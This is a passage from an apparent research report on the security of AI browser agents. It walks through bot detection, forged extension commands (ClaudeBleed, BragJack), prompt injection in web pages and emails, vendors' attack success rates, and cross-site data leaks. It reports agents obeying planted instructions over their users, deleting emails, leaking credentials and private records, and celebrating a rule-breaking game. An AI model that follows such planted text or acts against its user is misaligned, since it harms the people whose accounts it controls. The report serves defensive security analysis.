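| Browser Use | Test computer | Typed, with about 5.3 milliseconds between keys |
| Skyvern | Test computer | Typed, with about 9.5 milliseconds between keys, but filled in most of a long text directly |

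People typed far more slowly and less regularly than the agents. In a separate comparison, the researchers' program detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a website security company, detected only one.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate what a shop could achieve. The agents ran on a few machines, and the people were all students at one university. Each visit came entirely from an agent or entirely from a person, whereas real users take over from their agents halfway through. People who use password managers or dictation also enter text without typing it, so a shop might mistake some of them for agents. Vendors could make their agents type more slowly. The researchers tested Manus in the cloud, so the result may not apply to its browser extension.

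Agents could instead declare themselves. Wang and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, an emerging system in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. The signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. A shop could then apply a lower spending limit to agents or ask the customer to confirm an order by phone. If a customer disputed a purchase, the shop would have a record that an agent made it. Declared agents might also be less likely to trigger fraud checks meant for stolen accounts.

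The main drawback of having an agent declare itself is that a website can then easily block it. In August 2025 Amazon changed the file that lists which pages automated visitors may use, restricting bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A shop could also show declared agents different products or higher prices, and the user might never find out. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible agent partners, so some declared agents may gain access by agreement. Small vendors would probably find such agreements harder to get.

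Declaring an agent is also voluntary, and criminals have no reason to do it. If the August ruling stands, vendors whose agents run in the user's browser will have less reason to do it, because Perplexity avoided the injunction without identifying its agent. Websites might persuade more vendors to declare their agents by promising not to block agents that a customer has sent.

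## Commands from other extensions and programs on the same computer

An agent can have trouble distinguishing its user's commands from those sent by other software. In the kettle errand, the user's request travels from the side panel to the part of the agent that clicks and types. If another extension can send a request in the same form, the agent may carry it out in the user's logged-in accounts. Command authentication checks that an instruction came from the user or the vendor before the agent acts on it.

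A forged command from another extension or program reaches the model by the same route as the user's own requests, whereas prompt injection reaches it through the content it reads. Training a model to distrust web pages therefore doesn't specifically teach it to refuse forged commands. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes a technique called "Prompt Forcing", in which an extension gives the agent a complete set of instructions instead of hiding a few words in a page. Other attacks bypass the model and use the agent's powers directly.

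### Forged messages inside the browser

Browser makers assume that some web pages are hostile. Besides the same-origin policy, their main precaution is site isolation, which runs each website in a separate process. A malicious page that exploits a bug to take over its own process should still be unable to read a bank's page in another tab.

*Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) tested whether this protection still works when an agent is added. It examined two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions, including Sider (6 million users) and Nanobrowser (50,000).

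The products had broadly the same design. The user typed a request into a task panel, and a trusted process, separate from the web pages, passed it to the model and directed the work. The agent also had to read pages, so the processes that displayed them could send messages to the trusted process. Isolating the trusted process was supposed to ensure that a hostile page could send it content but never commands.

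The trusted process did not check who had sent a request. Once an attacker's page had taken over the process it ran in, it could send a message that appeared to come from the task panel, and the agent carried out the request. In eight of the nine products, this let the attacker use any function the agent offered. The exception was WebPilot, which only reads and summarises pages. All nine exposed stored data, such as chat histories, email addresses or the secret key for the user's account with a model provider.

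Lee and colleagues confirmed that the attacks worked on an older version of Chromium with known bugs. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference website and leaked the abstract of a submitted paper. In another, Nanobrowser wrote and sent a phishing email based on the victim's earlier chats. The researchers also tried prompt injection as an alternative, but it failed on tasks that needed several actions.

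The paper's reviewers were concerned that the attacker needs an exploitable memory bug in the browser. Lee and colleagues answer that such bugs are common. Between 2023 and 2025, Chrome averaged at least one bug every two months that let an attacker run code in a page's process. Most users receive the fix automatically, so each bug is probably useful for only a short time. But an attacker normally needs a second bug to get from one site's process to other sites, and these agents made the second bug unnecessary.

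The fix is fairly simple. The browser labels each message with its origin, and a hijacked page cannot change the label, so the trusted process only has to check it. By the time of the paper, BrowserOS had addressed the reported problems, while Lee and colleagues were still waiting for replies from the other developers. But BrowserOS had also changed how it handles requests, and they found that an ordinary malicious page could forge requests in the new design without any memory bug.

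### ClaudeBleed

LayerX, a company that sells browser security, found a related weakness in Claude in Chrome, which Lee and colleagues did not test. It reported the flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. The extension accepted instructions from Anthropic's website but did not check which software on the page had sent them. Chrome lets extensions add code to websites, so another extension could send instructions from inside Anthropic's page.

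According to LayerX, the other extension needed no special permissions, although it had to declare that it would run on Claude's website. LayerX's test extension made Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outsider and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. It also made Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

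Claude would normally have asked the user to approve some of these actions, but the extension could give the approval itself. LayerX found that Claude did not firmly tie each approval to a specific action. Claude consistently refused certain tasks, such as sharing a company's Drive files externally, so for these LayerX had to disguise what was on the page as well as forge the command.

Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the problem and that an upcoming version would remove the affected component. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the component but added an approval step in the side panel, where another extension cannot click. LayerX called this a partial fix. The step had no effect if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, and an extension could start a session in that mode even if the user had not chosen it.

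In July, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that researchers could still trigger Claude's actions from another extension and had alerted Anthropic several times. Anthropic has released many versions since, so these findings may not apply to the current one.

### BragJack

In September 2026, Weizman, a researcher at the security company Forever Security, published similar attacks on five products under the name BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that in each product, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepted commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. An extension that could take over this page could send its own commands to the assistant.

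The attacking extension needed two permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. Ad blockers use both, so a request for them would not look unusual. The results differed considerably between products:

| Product | What the extension could reach | Public severity score (out of 10) | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | 8.8 | $7,000 |
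| Comet | The agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | The agent | 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | The agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | The agent | None | $600 |

The Chrome attack gave an extension the assistant panel's access without sending the agent any commands. Unit 42, whose parent company also sells a browser, reported the flaw to Google in October 2025. According to its report, Chrome deliberately lets extensions change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special powers. But when Chrome loaded the same site in its assistant panel, it gave the site access to files, screenshots and the camera. Code that an extension had inserted into the page got the same access, and once the user had opened Gemini, it could switch on the camera without their consent.

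Google reproduced the problem and released a fix in early January 2026. Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic also paid rewards, which suggests they accepted the reports, but the details of those three attacks come from Forever Security's own account. The Hacker News describes all five as demonstrations, not attacks on real users.

On 4 November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how a malicious browser extension could run code outside the browser. Claude Dispatch was a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude desktop app, which can run commands on the user's computer. An extension that controlled Claude's website could use Dispatch to run its own code on that computer. The extension could be on a different computer signed in to the same Claude account, so one on somebody's home computer could reach their work laptop.

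Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman argues that this does not solve the underlying problem, because other features, including Cowork sessions, also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. This concern about the design is reasonable, but such a feature is safe if it can reliably distinguish the user's commands from an extension's.

### Claude's bridge to local programs

Anthropic also deliberately lets other programs on the computer use Claude's browser tools. For example, a programmer might ask Claude Code to build a web page, open it in Chrome and check that the buttons work. To make this possible, Claude Code and the Claude desktop app each install a small program that passes commands to the browser extension. The file that Hanff complained about in April appears to have been for this connection.

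Island reported in July 2026 that the bridge offered 19 tools, which could open sites, read pages, fill in forms, upload files, take screenshots and run code inside a page. Any program on the computer could use them, because the bridge did not require a password or any other proof of identity. Leibovich, a product director at Island, used an AI coding agent to build a program that could call these tools in about 10 minutes.

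Island is mainly concerned about workplaces. An employer's IT department would see no record of which pages a program had read through the bridge or what it had done there. The employer also could not allow the tools on one site and forbid them on another, or stop a program from copying confidential text. Every program that connected got all the tools for every site the user had open, including any that held the company's customer records.

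Yet Island also writes that "None of this is a vulnerability" and calls the bridge well engineered for a developer on a personal machine. It argues that a design for one person's computer does not suit a company, and recommends its own browser instead, which records and restricts agents' actions. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about Island's conclusion that businesses need a different browser. It does not make the technical description wrong, and Island's admission that the bridge works as intended weakens its own sales pitch.

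### If hostile software is already on the computer

A common defence of designs like the bridge is that nothing can protect a computer that is already running hostile software. This is largely true of ordinary programs. A malicious program running under the user's account can usually copy files, record keystrokes and imitate mouse clicks without any help from an agent. Even if the bridge required a password, the program might find the copy that Claude Code stores. Lee and colleagues accept that malware with access to the disk can steal an agent's stored conversations.

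The defence is less convincing when a legitimate program has been manipulated. Leibovich's coding agent worked out how to use the bridge because he wanted it to. Another coding agent might do the same after reading instructions planted in a file, and could then act in the user's email account even though nobody had installed malware. Authentication would help, since a legitimate program would not normally search for another program's password. A log would also let the user see afterwards what had happened.

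The defence mostly fails for browser extensions. Chrome gives an extension fewer powers than an ordinary program, and Unit 42 notes that Chrome also prevents extensions from commanding one another. In ClaudeBleed, an extension that could run only on Claude's website was able to use Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub through Claude. Security specialists call a program in Claude's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. CyberScoop quotes LayerX as saying the flaw "effectively breaks Chrome's extension security".

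A malicious extension gains less from controlling the agent when it already has broad permissions. An extension that can change every site can read an open inbox by itself, so controlling the agent in Edge or Opera Neon would mainly save the attacker some work. Access to the camera and local files is a more serious gain, because the permissions used in BragJack do not normally provide it. SquareX's demonstration against Comet is closer to the lost-computer case, since the researchers installed a fake version of a built-in extension by hand.

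An attack that starts with an extension requires the victim to install it first, which is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Unit 42 says this requirement is why security researchers have often taken little interest in such attacks. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Extensions*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, warns that malicious extensions can imitate legitimate ones in a browser's store and that the store's automatic checks may not be hard to defeat. Criminals have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to their existing users, so even people who chose carefully may be exposed.

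Vendors can close much of this gap without making their models better at resisting deception. LayerX recommends that Claude's extension accept only signed requests or messages from named extensions, and that each approval work once, for one action. Limiting approvals this way would also reduce the damage if someone found a new way to send commands, because an approval to read a page could not be reused to share a file.

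Users can partly protect themselves by running the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions, since Chrome keeps a different set of extensions for each profile. This would have kept out the kind of extension used in ClaudeBleed and BragJack, but it would not stop a hostile program elsewhere on the computer. It would have stopped the attack through Dispatch only if every browser signed in to the same Claude account was also free of malicious extensions.

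## Instructions hidden in web pages

An attacker can also mislead a browser agent without installing anything on the victim's computer. Anybody can post a product review, comment on a social network or send an email, and an agent may read the text while working on something else. In the kettle errand, a stranger could write a review instructing AI assistants to open the customer's email and forward the latest messages. If the agent obeyed, the attack would succeed without a browser bug or a mistake by the user. Parker calls this kind of prompt injection the primary new threat to all browsers with agents.

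### Why a model can mistake a page for a request

A language model receives its input as one sequence. For a browser agent, this sequence typically contains the vendor's standing instructions, then the user's request, then the content of each page the agent opens. The agent's software can label each part, but the labels are in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Using screenshots instead of page text doesn't avoid this problem, because the model also reads the words in images.

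Databases have a similar weakness when programmers use them carelessly. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type part of a command and change what the database does. The standard remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent separation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes their inability to distinguish data from instructions as a fundamental limitation that makes prompt injection possible.

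Current models usually distinguish the user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Google uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs Gemini to strongly prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. These methods make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but they can't guarantee that it won't, as a database can guarantee that it won't run data as commands. They can fail when an attacker finds a wording or a situation that the training did not cover.

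Vendors can't tell an agent to ignore every instruction on a page, because many of those instructions are useful. A form may require the date in a particular order, and a shop may tell customers to print a label before they return a kettle. If the user asks the agent to handle the return, it has to follow the shop's instructions. The model has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and a skilled attacker will write instructions that appear to serve it.

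*Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a test by Anthropic in which an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and added that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added new safeguards, Claude recognised the same email as probable phishing.

Some planted text is invisible to a person looking at the page. Anthropic tested instructions in hidden form fields, web addresses and tab titles. On a small set of four browser-specific attack types, its new safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

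### Why the harm depends on the agent's authority

A chatbot without tools that follows a planted instruction gives the user a bad answer, but a browser agent can act on the instruction in the user's accounts. The agent is then a confused deputy, as Claude was in the ClaudeBleed attack. A stranger who plants an instruction in a kettle review has no right to read the customer's email, but the agent can open it, and the mail provider sees only the customer's normal session.

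In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic warns that injection is especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and take actions. An agent that can read email but cannot send anything has few ways to pass the contents to an attacker, and one that sees no private data has little to leak. Most browser agents can do both, and an attacker can reach many of them by putting one piece of text on a public page, without targeting specific users.

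The risk from planted instructions depends on both the attack success rate and the harm an agent could do if an attack succeeds. An agent that obeys one planted instruction in a hundred but is not logged in to any accounts may be safer than an agent that obeys one in ten thousand and has access to a bank account.

### Anthropic's attack rates

Anthropic has published much more about these attacks than its competitors. In a comparison from June 2026, VentureBeat found that the Opus 4.8 system card reported injection tests in four settings, including browsers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Anthropic's failures are therefore easier to find, but this is not evidence that its products are worse.

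The figures below come from at least three tests, so the table does not show a single trend. The models in the last two rows used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

| Published | Model | Test | Successful attempts before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not stated | 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
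| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 attempts in each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Later in 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 environments, 10 attempts in each | 3.70% | 0% |

The August 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic measured them with Claude in an experimental autonomous mode, before a pilot with 1,000 users. A user who approved each step might have stopped some of the successful attacks.

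For the November test, Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The company warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

A later experiment supports that caution. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available, it reported retesting Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The retest used newer attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. This time 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded, compared with 1.4% in the November test. Anthropic had also turned on extended thinking, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the main change was in the attacks, and the 1.4% figure measured resistance only to the earlier set.

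Attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in Anthropic's previous automated test, so the company worked with red-teamers to find new attacks on more complex websites. Without safeguards, 31.5% of the new attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 81 of the 129 environments. With safeguards, 0.5% succeeded, across five environments. When Opus 4.8 ran without extended thinking, 17.8% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them.

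In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic repeats the figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the 129 environments are almost certainly the same ones. Opus 5 without safeguards was much more resistant, and attacks succeeded in 11 environments. With auto mode, no attack succeeded in any environment, with or without extended thinking.

Auto mode adds two safeguards to the model. Probes examine page content for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier checks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic, an attack has to defeat both independently. The two checks are separate in the software, but they could still fail for the same reason. An instruction that looks like a natural part of the user's task might get past the probes and lead to an action that the classifier also allows.

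Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 with auto mode, and one attempt in about 1,290 succeeded. Much of the improvement from 0.5% to zero therefore seems to come from better safeguards rather than the newer model. More capable models are not reliably more resistant. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded against either model.

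With both safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low in severity. Anthropic has already replaced Opus 5, the model that scored zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released another card in November, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection among its contents.

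### What zero successes in 129 environments can show

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each environment is an independent trial, with the same probability *p* that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. The probability of no successes in 129 environments is then (1 − *p*)^129. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.3%. If the rate were higher, a test of this size would have found at least one success more than 95% of the time. The result is compatible with a rate of zero, but also with one vulnerable environment in 50.

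Using all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 environments would lower the bound to about 0.23%. But the higher bound is safer to use because the ten attempts in each environment are not independent: an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist a similar attack on the same page.

A low success rate can still matter when there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, as with Opus 4.8 and its safeguards, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The 200 attempts could be one attacker's messages to one person, or a single comment that 200 people's agents read. In the second case each user's risk is small, but the attacker may not care which user's agent follows the instructions.

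Anthropic's tests also show that real attempts are far from independent. In its coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 67% of the scenarios should have had at least one success. Only 13 of the 40, about a third, did.

The successes were concentrated in a few weak spots. This was even clearer when Opus 5 controlled a whole computer without safeguards. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. An attacker who found such a weakness could keep using it, so the average rate would understate the danger.

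The 129 environments are not a random sample of the web, and neither calculation accounts for attackers who adapt. A real attacker can study why one attempt failed before making the next. Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, in which stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences.

Anthropic calls its browser test adaptive because of how red-teamers found the attacks. According to the Opus 4.8 card, they developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used the same ones on other models. If the set did not change, nobody in the Opus 5 test was adjusting attacks to get past Opus 5 with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also held a one-week competition with prizes, in which red-teamers attacked the model directly, though without its safeguards. Anthropic was still setting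 up the equivalent for Opus 5 when the Opus 5 card came out.

Anthropic argues that its tests favour attackers in other ways, because a real attacker usually does not know the details of the target's system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument applies well to someone who posts a comment and waits for strangers' agents to read it, but less well to an attacker who pays for a Claude subscription, practises on their own copy of the extension and publishes only the version that works.

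The Opus 5 card also compares Claude with other companies' models on a benchmark of planted instructions. Gray Swan, a security firm, built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models, in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer control. Attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others as their vendors offered them to the public. Anthropic published these results, but outsiders supplied the attacks.

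### BioShocking and PleaseFix

Outside researchers usually ask whether any attack works, which is a different question from Anthropic's. They can keep changing an attack until it succeeds. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes BioShocking, an attack that LayerX demonstrated in June 2026 on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

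LayerX's web page presented six agents with a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent was acting as if the normal rules did not apply, the game led it to the user's private code repository. There, all six agents copied a harmless test file that stood in for login credentials and sent it to the attacker. None identified this as a violation of its rules, and they wrote celebratory messages about finishing the game.

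LayerX designed its demonstration to succeed, so six successes out of six do not mean that the attack works every time. The test also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 129 environments, because Mascellino gives no model versions. VentureBeat still treated Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's current model that month, so LayerX probably tested Opus 4.8 or an older model.

BioShocking shows why planted instructions are hard to detect by their wording. Each step made sense within the game, so a filter looking for obvious commands might have found nothing suspicious. A check on the action would have had a better chance of catching the attack, because sending credentials to an unknown website is suspicious whatever story led up to it.

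According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without making a change, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX said it failed. LayerX recommended that agents ask users before reading from a logged-in account and warn them when a page tells the agent that the usual rules no longer apply.

Researchers presented the other major set of attacks, PleaseFix, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* summarises demonstrations against Atlas and Claude in Chrome. A malicious social media comment redirected Atlas, and a specially written email redirected Claude. Both agents were running in browsers where the user was already logged in to services such as Gmail, Slack and Amazon.

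In the demonstrations, agents sent phishing messages, shared files, extracted data from emails and redirected a shopping order. They also intercepted account resets, which shows how access to email can lead to other accounts. Some attacks reached services running on the user's computer. Approval prompts did not stop every attack. The research did not confirm that criminals use these attacks widely.

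The researchers call the underlying problem an "intent collision" because the agent reasons over the attacker's text and the user's request together, so the attacker's text can change the agent's goal. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the agent can look for another route when a website blocks the first one.

PointGuard AI, which sells protection for AI agents, does not give model versions or describe the vendors' replies or fixes. The researchers began reporting individual problems to vendors in late 2025 and early 2026, so at least some of the demonstrations probably used models older than Opus 4.8. OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to shut down three days after the findings became widely known. PleaseFix is therefore strong evidence of what a successful injection can do in a logged-in browser, but weak evidence of how often one would succeed against today's products.

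### Google's User Alignment Critic

Google assumes that planted text will sometimes mislead the main model. According to Parker, a planner model in Chrome reads the pages and proposes each action, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Google based the design partly on earlier research that separated a trusted model from one that handles untrusted content.

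The critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. In the kettle errand, a planted review might lead the planner to propose opening the user's email. The critic would compare that proposal with the request for an order number, without access to the review, and should veto the action.

After vetoing an action, the critic gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try another approach. If its attempts keep failing, the planner can return control to the user. Feedback helps when the planner has made an ordinary mistake, but it also gives a planner that is still following an attacker's instruction another chance to propose an action the critic will accept.

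The critic's limited view protects it but also restricts what it can judge. Suppose the user asks for the best-reviewed kettle under $50, and a seller has planted text that steers the agent to a poor one. Adding a $45 kettle to the basket appears to fit the request, and the critic cannot read the reviews to check whether that kettle is the best-reviewed. Broad requests are also hard to judge. If the user says "deal with my inbox", the critic may not be able to tell whether forwarding a message serves the user or an attacker.

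An attack may also involve no suspicious action. Planted text could make the agent report the wrong order number or leave an important warning out of a summary. The critic checks proposed actions, so it would probably have nothing to veto.

Parker writes that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", but some of an attacker's words might still reach it if the planner copies them from a page into a proposed action, for example as text to type into a form. Parker does not list what the metadata contains, so an outsider cannot tell how serious this risk is.

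The critic is one of several layers of defense. A classifier looks for injection on every page the agent sees, a variant of the critic checks whether a new site is relevant to the task, and Chrome tries to get the user's approval before sensitive actions. Google also runs automated attacks against the agent and uses their success rates to judge changes, but Parker's account does not include the rates. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 to demonstrate a serious breach of these protections.

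Anthropic's action classifier similarly compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Both products rely on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Comet's block on internal browser pages is a fixed rule that applies the same way every time, but a fixed rule can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email forwarded.

### Whether anyone can solve the problem

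OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That statement is a year old and predates most of the results above, but OpenAI's models remained vulnerable in the months that followed. In the Gray Swan comparison, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

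The Decoder's headline is more optimistic about Anthropic, although the article notes that the zero figure depended on auto mode. Anthropic itself has been more careful, calling prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025 and a "moving target" when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying users.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. One standard is a guarantee that page content can never act as an instruction, which no vendor has and better test scores will not provide. If a solution only has to make attacks rare enough for people to accept the risk, Anthropic's results are real progress, and OpenAI's pessimism may prove too strong.

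The acceptable success rate for these attacks depends on whether the damage can be undone. Card companies tolerate some fraud because they can limit purchases on a card and refund the customer. Nobody can recall a private email once an agent has forwarded it to a stranger, so even a very low success rate may be too high for an agent with free access to the user's inbox.

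## Limits on what the agent may carry from one site to another

An attacker who gets an agent to follow a planted instruction gains less if the agent cannot carry what it has read on one site to another. The same-origin policy does not prevent this transfer, because it restricts the code in web pages. An agent reads a site as the user would, keeps the text in its conversation history and can later type it into another site.

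A rule based only on which two sites are involved cannot allow a transfer the user wants and block one the user would refuse. Suppose the kettle from the earlier errand has broken, and the user asks the agent to find the same model at a cheaper shop. The agent needs to copy the model number from the first shop's order page into the second shop's search box. But the order page also shows the user's home address, and somebody has planted text in a review at the second shop telling AI assistants to put the customer's address in a public comment. The user would refuse to send the address, although it would travel between the same two shops as the model number.

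### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven products handled the boundary between sites, using small web pages about an invented person called Alice. One page said that Alice likes cats, and a frame inside it, sometimes from a different origin, said that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes, and an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame.

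Atlas in its Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension and Comet read frames from other origins. Brave's Leo, Copilot in Microsoft Edge and Firefox's AI Mode did not read frames, even from the same origin. Although Copilot ignored frames, it was the only agent that read tabs from different sites without the user's permission.

The researchers demonstrated a complete theft against Atlas. Planted text on a test page led the agent to copy the contents of a frame from another site into a form that sent them to the page's owner. The attack also worked in reverse, letting a frame's owner steal from the surrounding page. The reverse attack is more worrying in practice because many sites with private information refuse to appear in a frame, but plenty of them display advertisements in frames.

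Gemini, Claude and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, because each could read content from one origin and type into another. A simple injection did not work on them, and the researchers did not try to develop a better one. The study therefore shows what a successful injection could do in these three products, but not how likely an injection was to succeed.

Comet also carried content from one site to another without any injection. Late in the tests, it listed animals from pages that the researchers had visited earlier, including pages on other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a phishing page with a false phone number for a bank could enter an agent's memory in the same way, and that the agent might later give the user that number as genuine. They didn't test this example.

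All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack. This objection has some force because the demonstration used simplified planted text, but it leaves the model's resistance to injection as the only barrier between sites. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper came out. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner web page, last updated in April 2026, lists Firefox as having declined the report but still includes it among the vendors that had not replied.

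Trail of Bits found similar leaks in several products but did not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate publication. In one test, planted text made the agent open a service where the user was logged in and send a name from that page to an outsider. Trail of Bits blames the leaks on inadequate isolation and compares them to attacks that web developers learned to prevent years ago.

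### How often agents leak between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents leak private information from one site to another, using a benchmark of imitation websites called SOPBench. The agent first does an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then does another task on a page such as a Reddit thread or a Google form, where an attacker has planted a request for that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the requested information.

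Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results for BrowserOS varied with the destination. With GPT-5.4, it copied pharmacy records into a Reddit thread in 5% of runs but into a Google form every time. People normally enter personal details in forms, so the request may have looked more natural there.

These rates are far higher than those Anthropic reports for Claude in Chrome, which SOPBench did not include. The models and safeguards differ, and the attacker's job in SOPBench is fairly easy because the private information is already in the agent's history and the user has just asked the agent to write something on the attacker's page.

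BrowserOS violated the policy in 100% of runs in one arrangement that involved no attacker. A page displayed another site's private page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a text box. It is hard to blame the agent for including the frame when the user had asked for the whole page, though a user might not realise that the frame belonged to another site. The agent committed no violations when it visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text. The 100% figure comes from an awkward page layout and does not measure how often violations happen in everyday use.

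### Google's lists of permitted sites

Google's design, called Agent Origin Sets, limits which sites the agent can use during a task. In Parker's description, it would handle the search for a cheaper kettle roughly as follows, with the order page already open:

1. The planner model proposes using the two shops.
2. A gating function, which does not see web content, checks that each shop is relevant to the request.
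3. The first shop goes into a read-only set. The second goes into a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type.
4. Chrome withholds frames from origins outside these sets, so the model never receives a third party's advertisement.
5. The agent types the model number into the second shop's search box.
6. If the planted review makes the planner propose opening the user's email, Chrome checks whether the webmail site is relevant and should refuse.

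The sets do not stop the agent from posting the address because, like the model number, it comes from a site the agent may read and goes to one where the agent may type. Google would have to rely on the User Alignment Critic or a request for confirmation to catch the post. A model could also hide private information in a URL it makes up, so a fixed rule in Chrome restricts model-generated URLs to known public ones.

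In December 2025, Parker wrote that Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set. A few weeks later, the Washington researchers found that Gemini could read frames from other origins. This is consistent with Chrome not yet limiting what the agent could read, but the researchers tested frames with ordinary questions about a page, not an auto browse task.

Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, reported that Google was tuning its defences based on how people used auto browse. In a June 2026 copy of the Chromium (2025) source code, the check on moves between origins was on by default, but a setting to confirm each new origin was off. Google can change these settings for users, so the defaults do not show what any particular copy of Chrome does.

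In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still said that Google was extending the practice of limiting the agent to relevant sites, and it did not mention a separate read-only set. Google has published no figures for how many leaks the sets prevent or how many useful tasks they interrupt.

### SOPGuard's approval of transfers

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, tracks information as well as sites. When the agent reads the order page, SOPGuard stores the text and labels it with the first shop's origin. If the agent then writes "the user owns a K200 kettle" in its notes, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which stored text the note came from and gives the note the same label.

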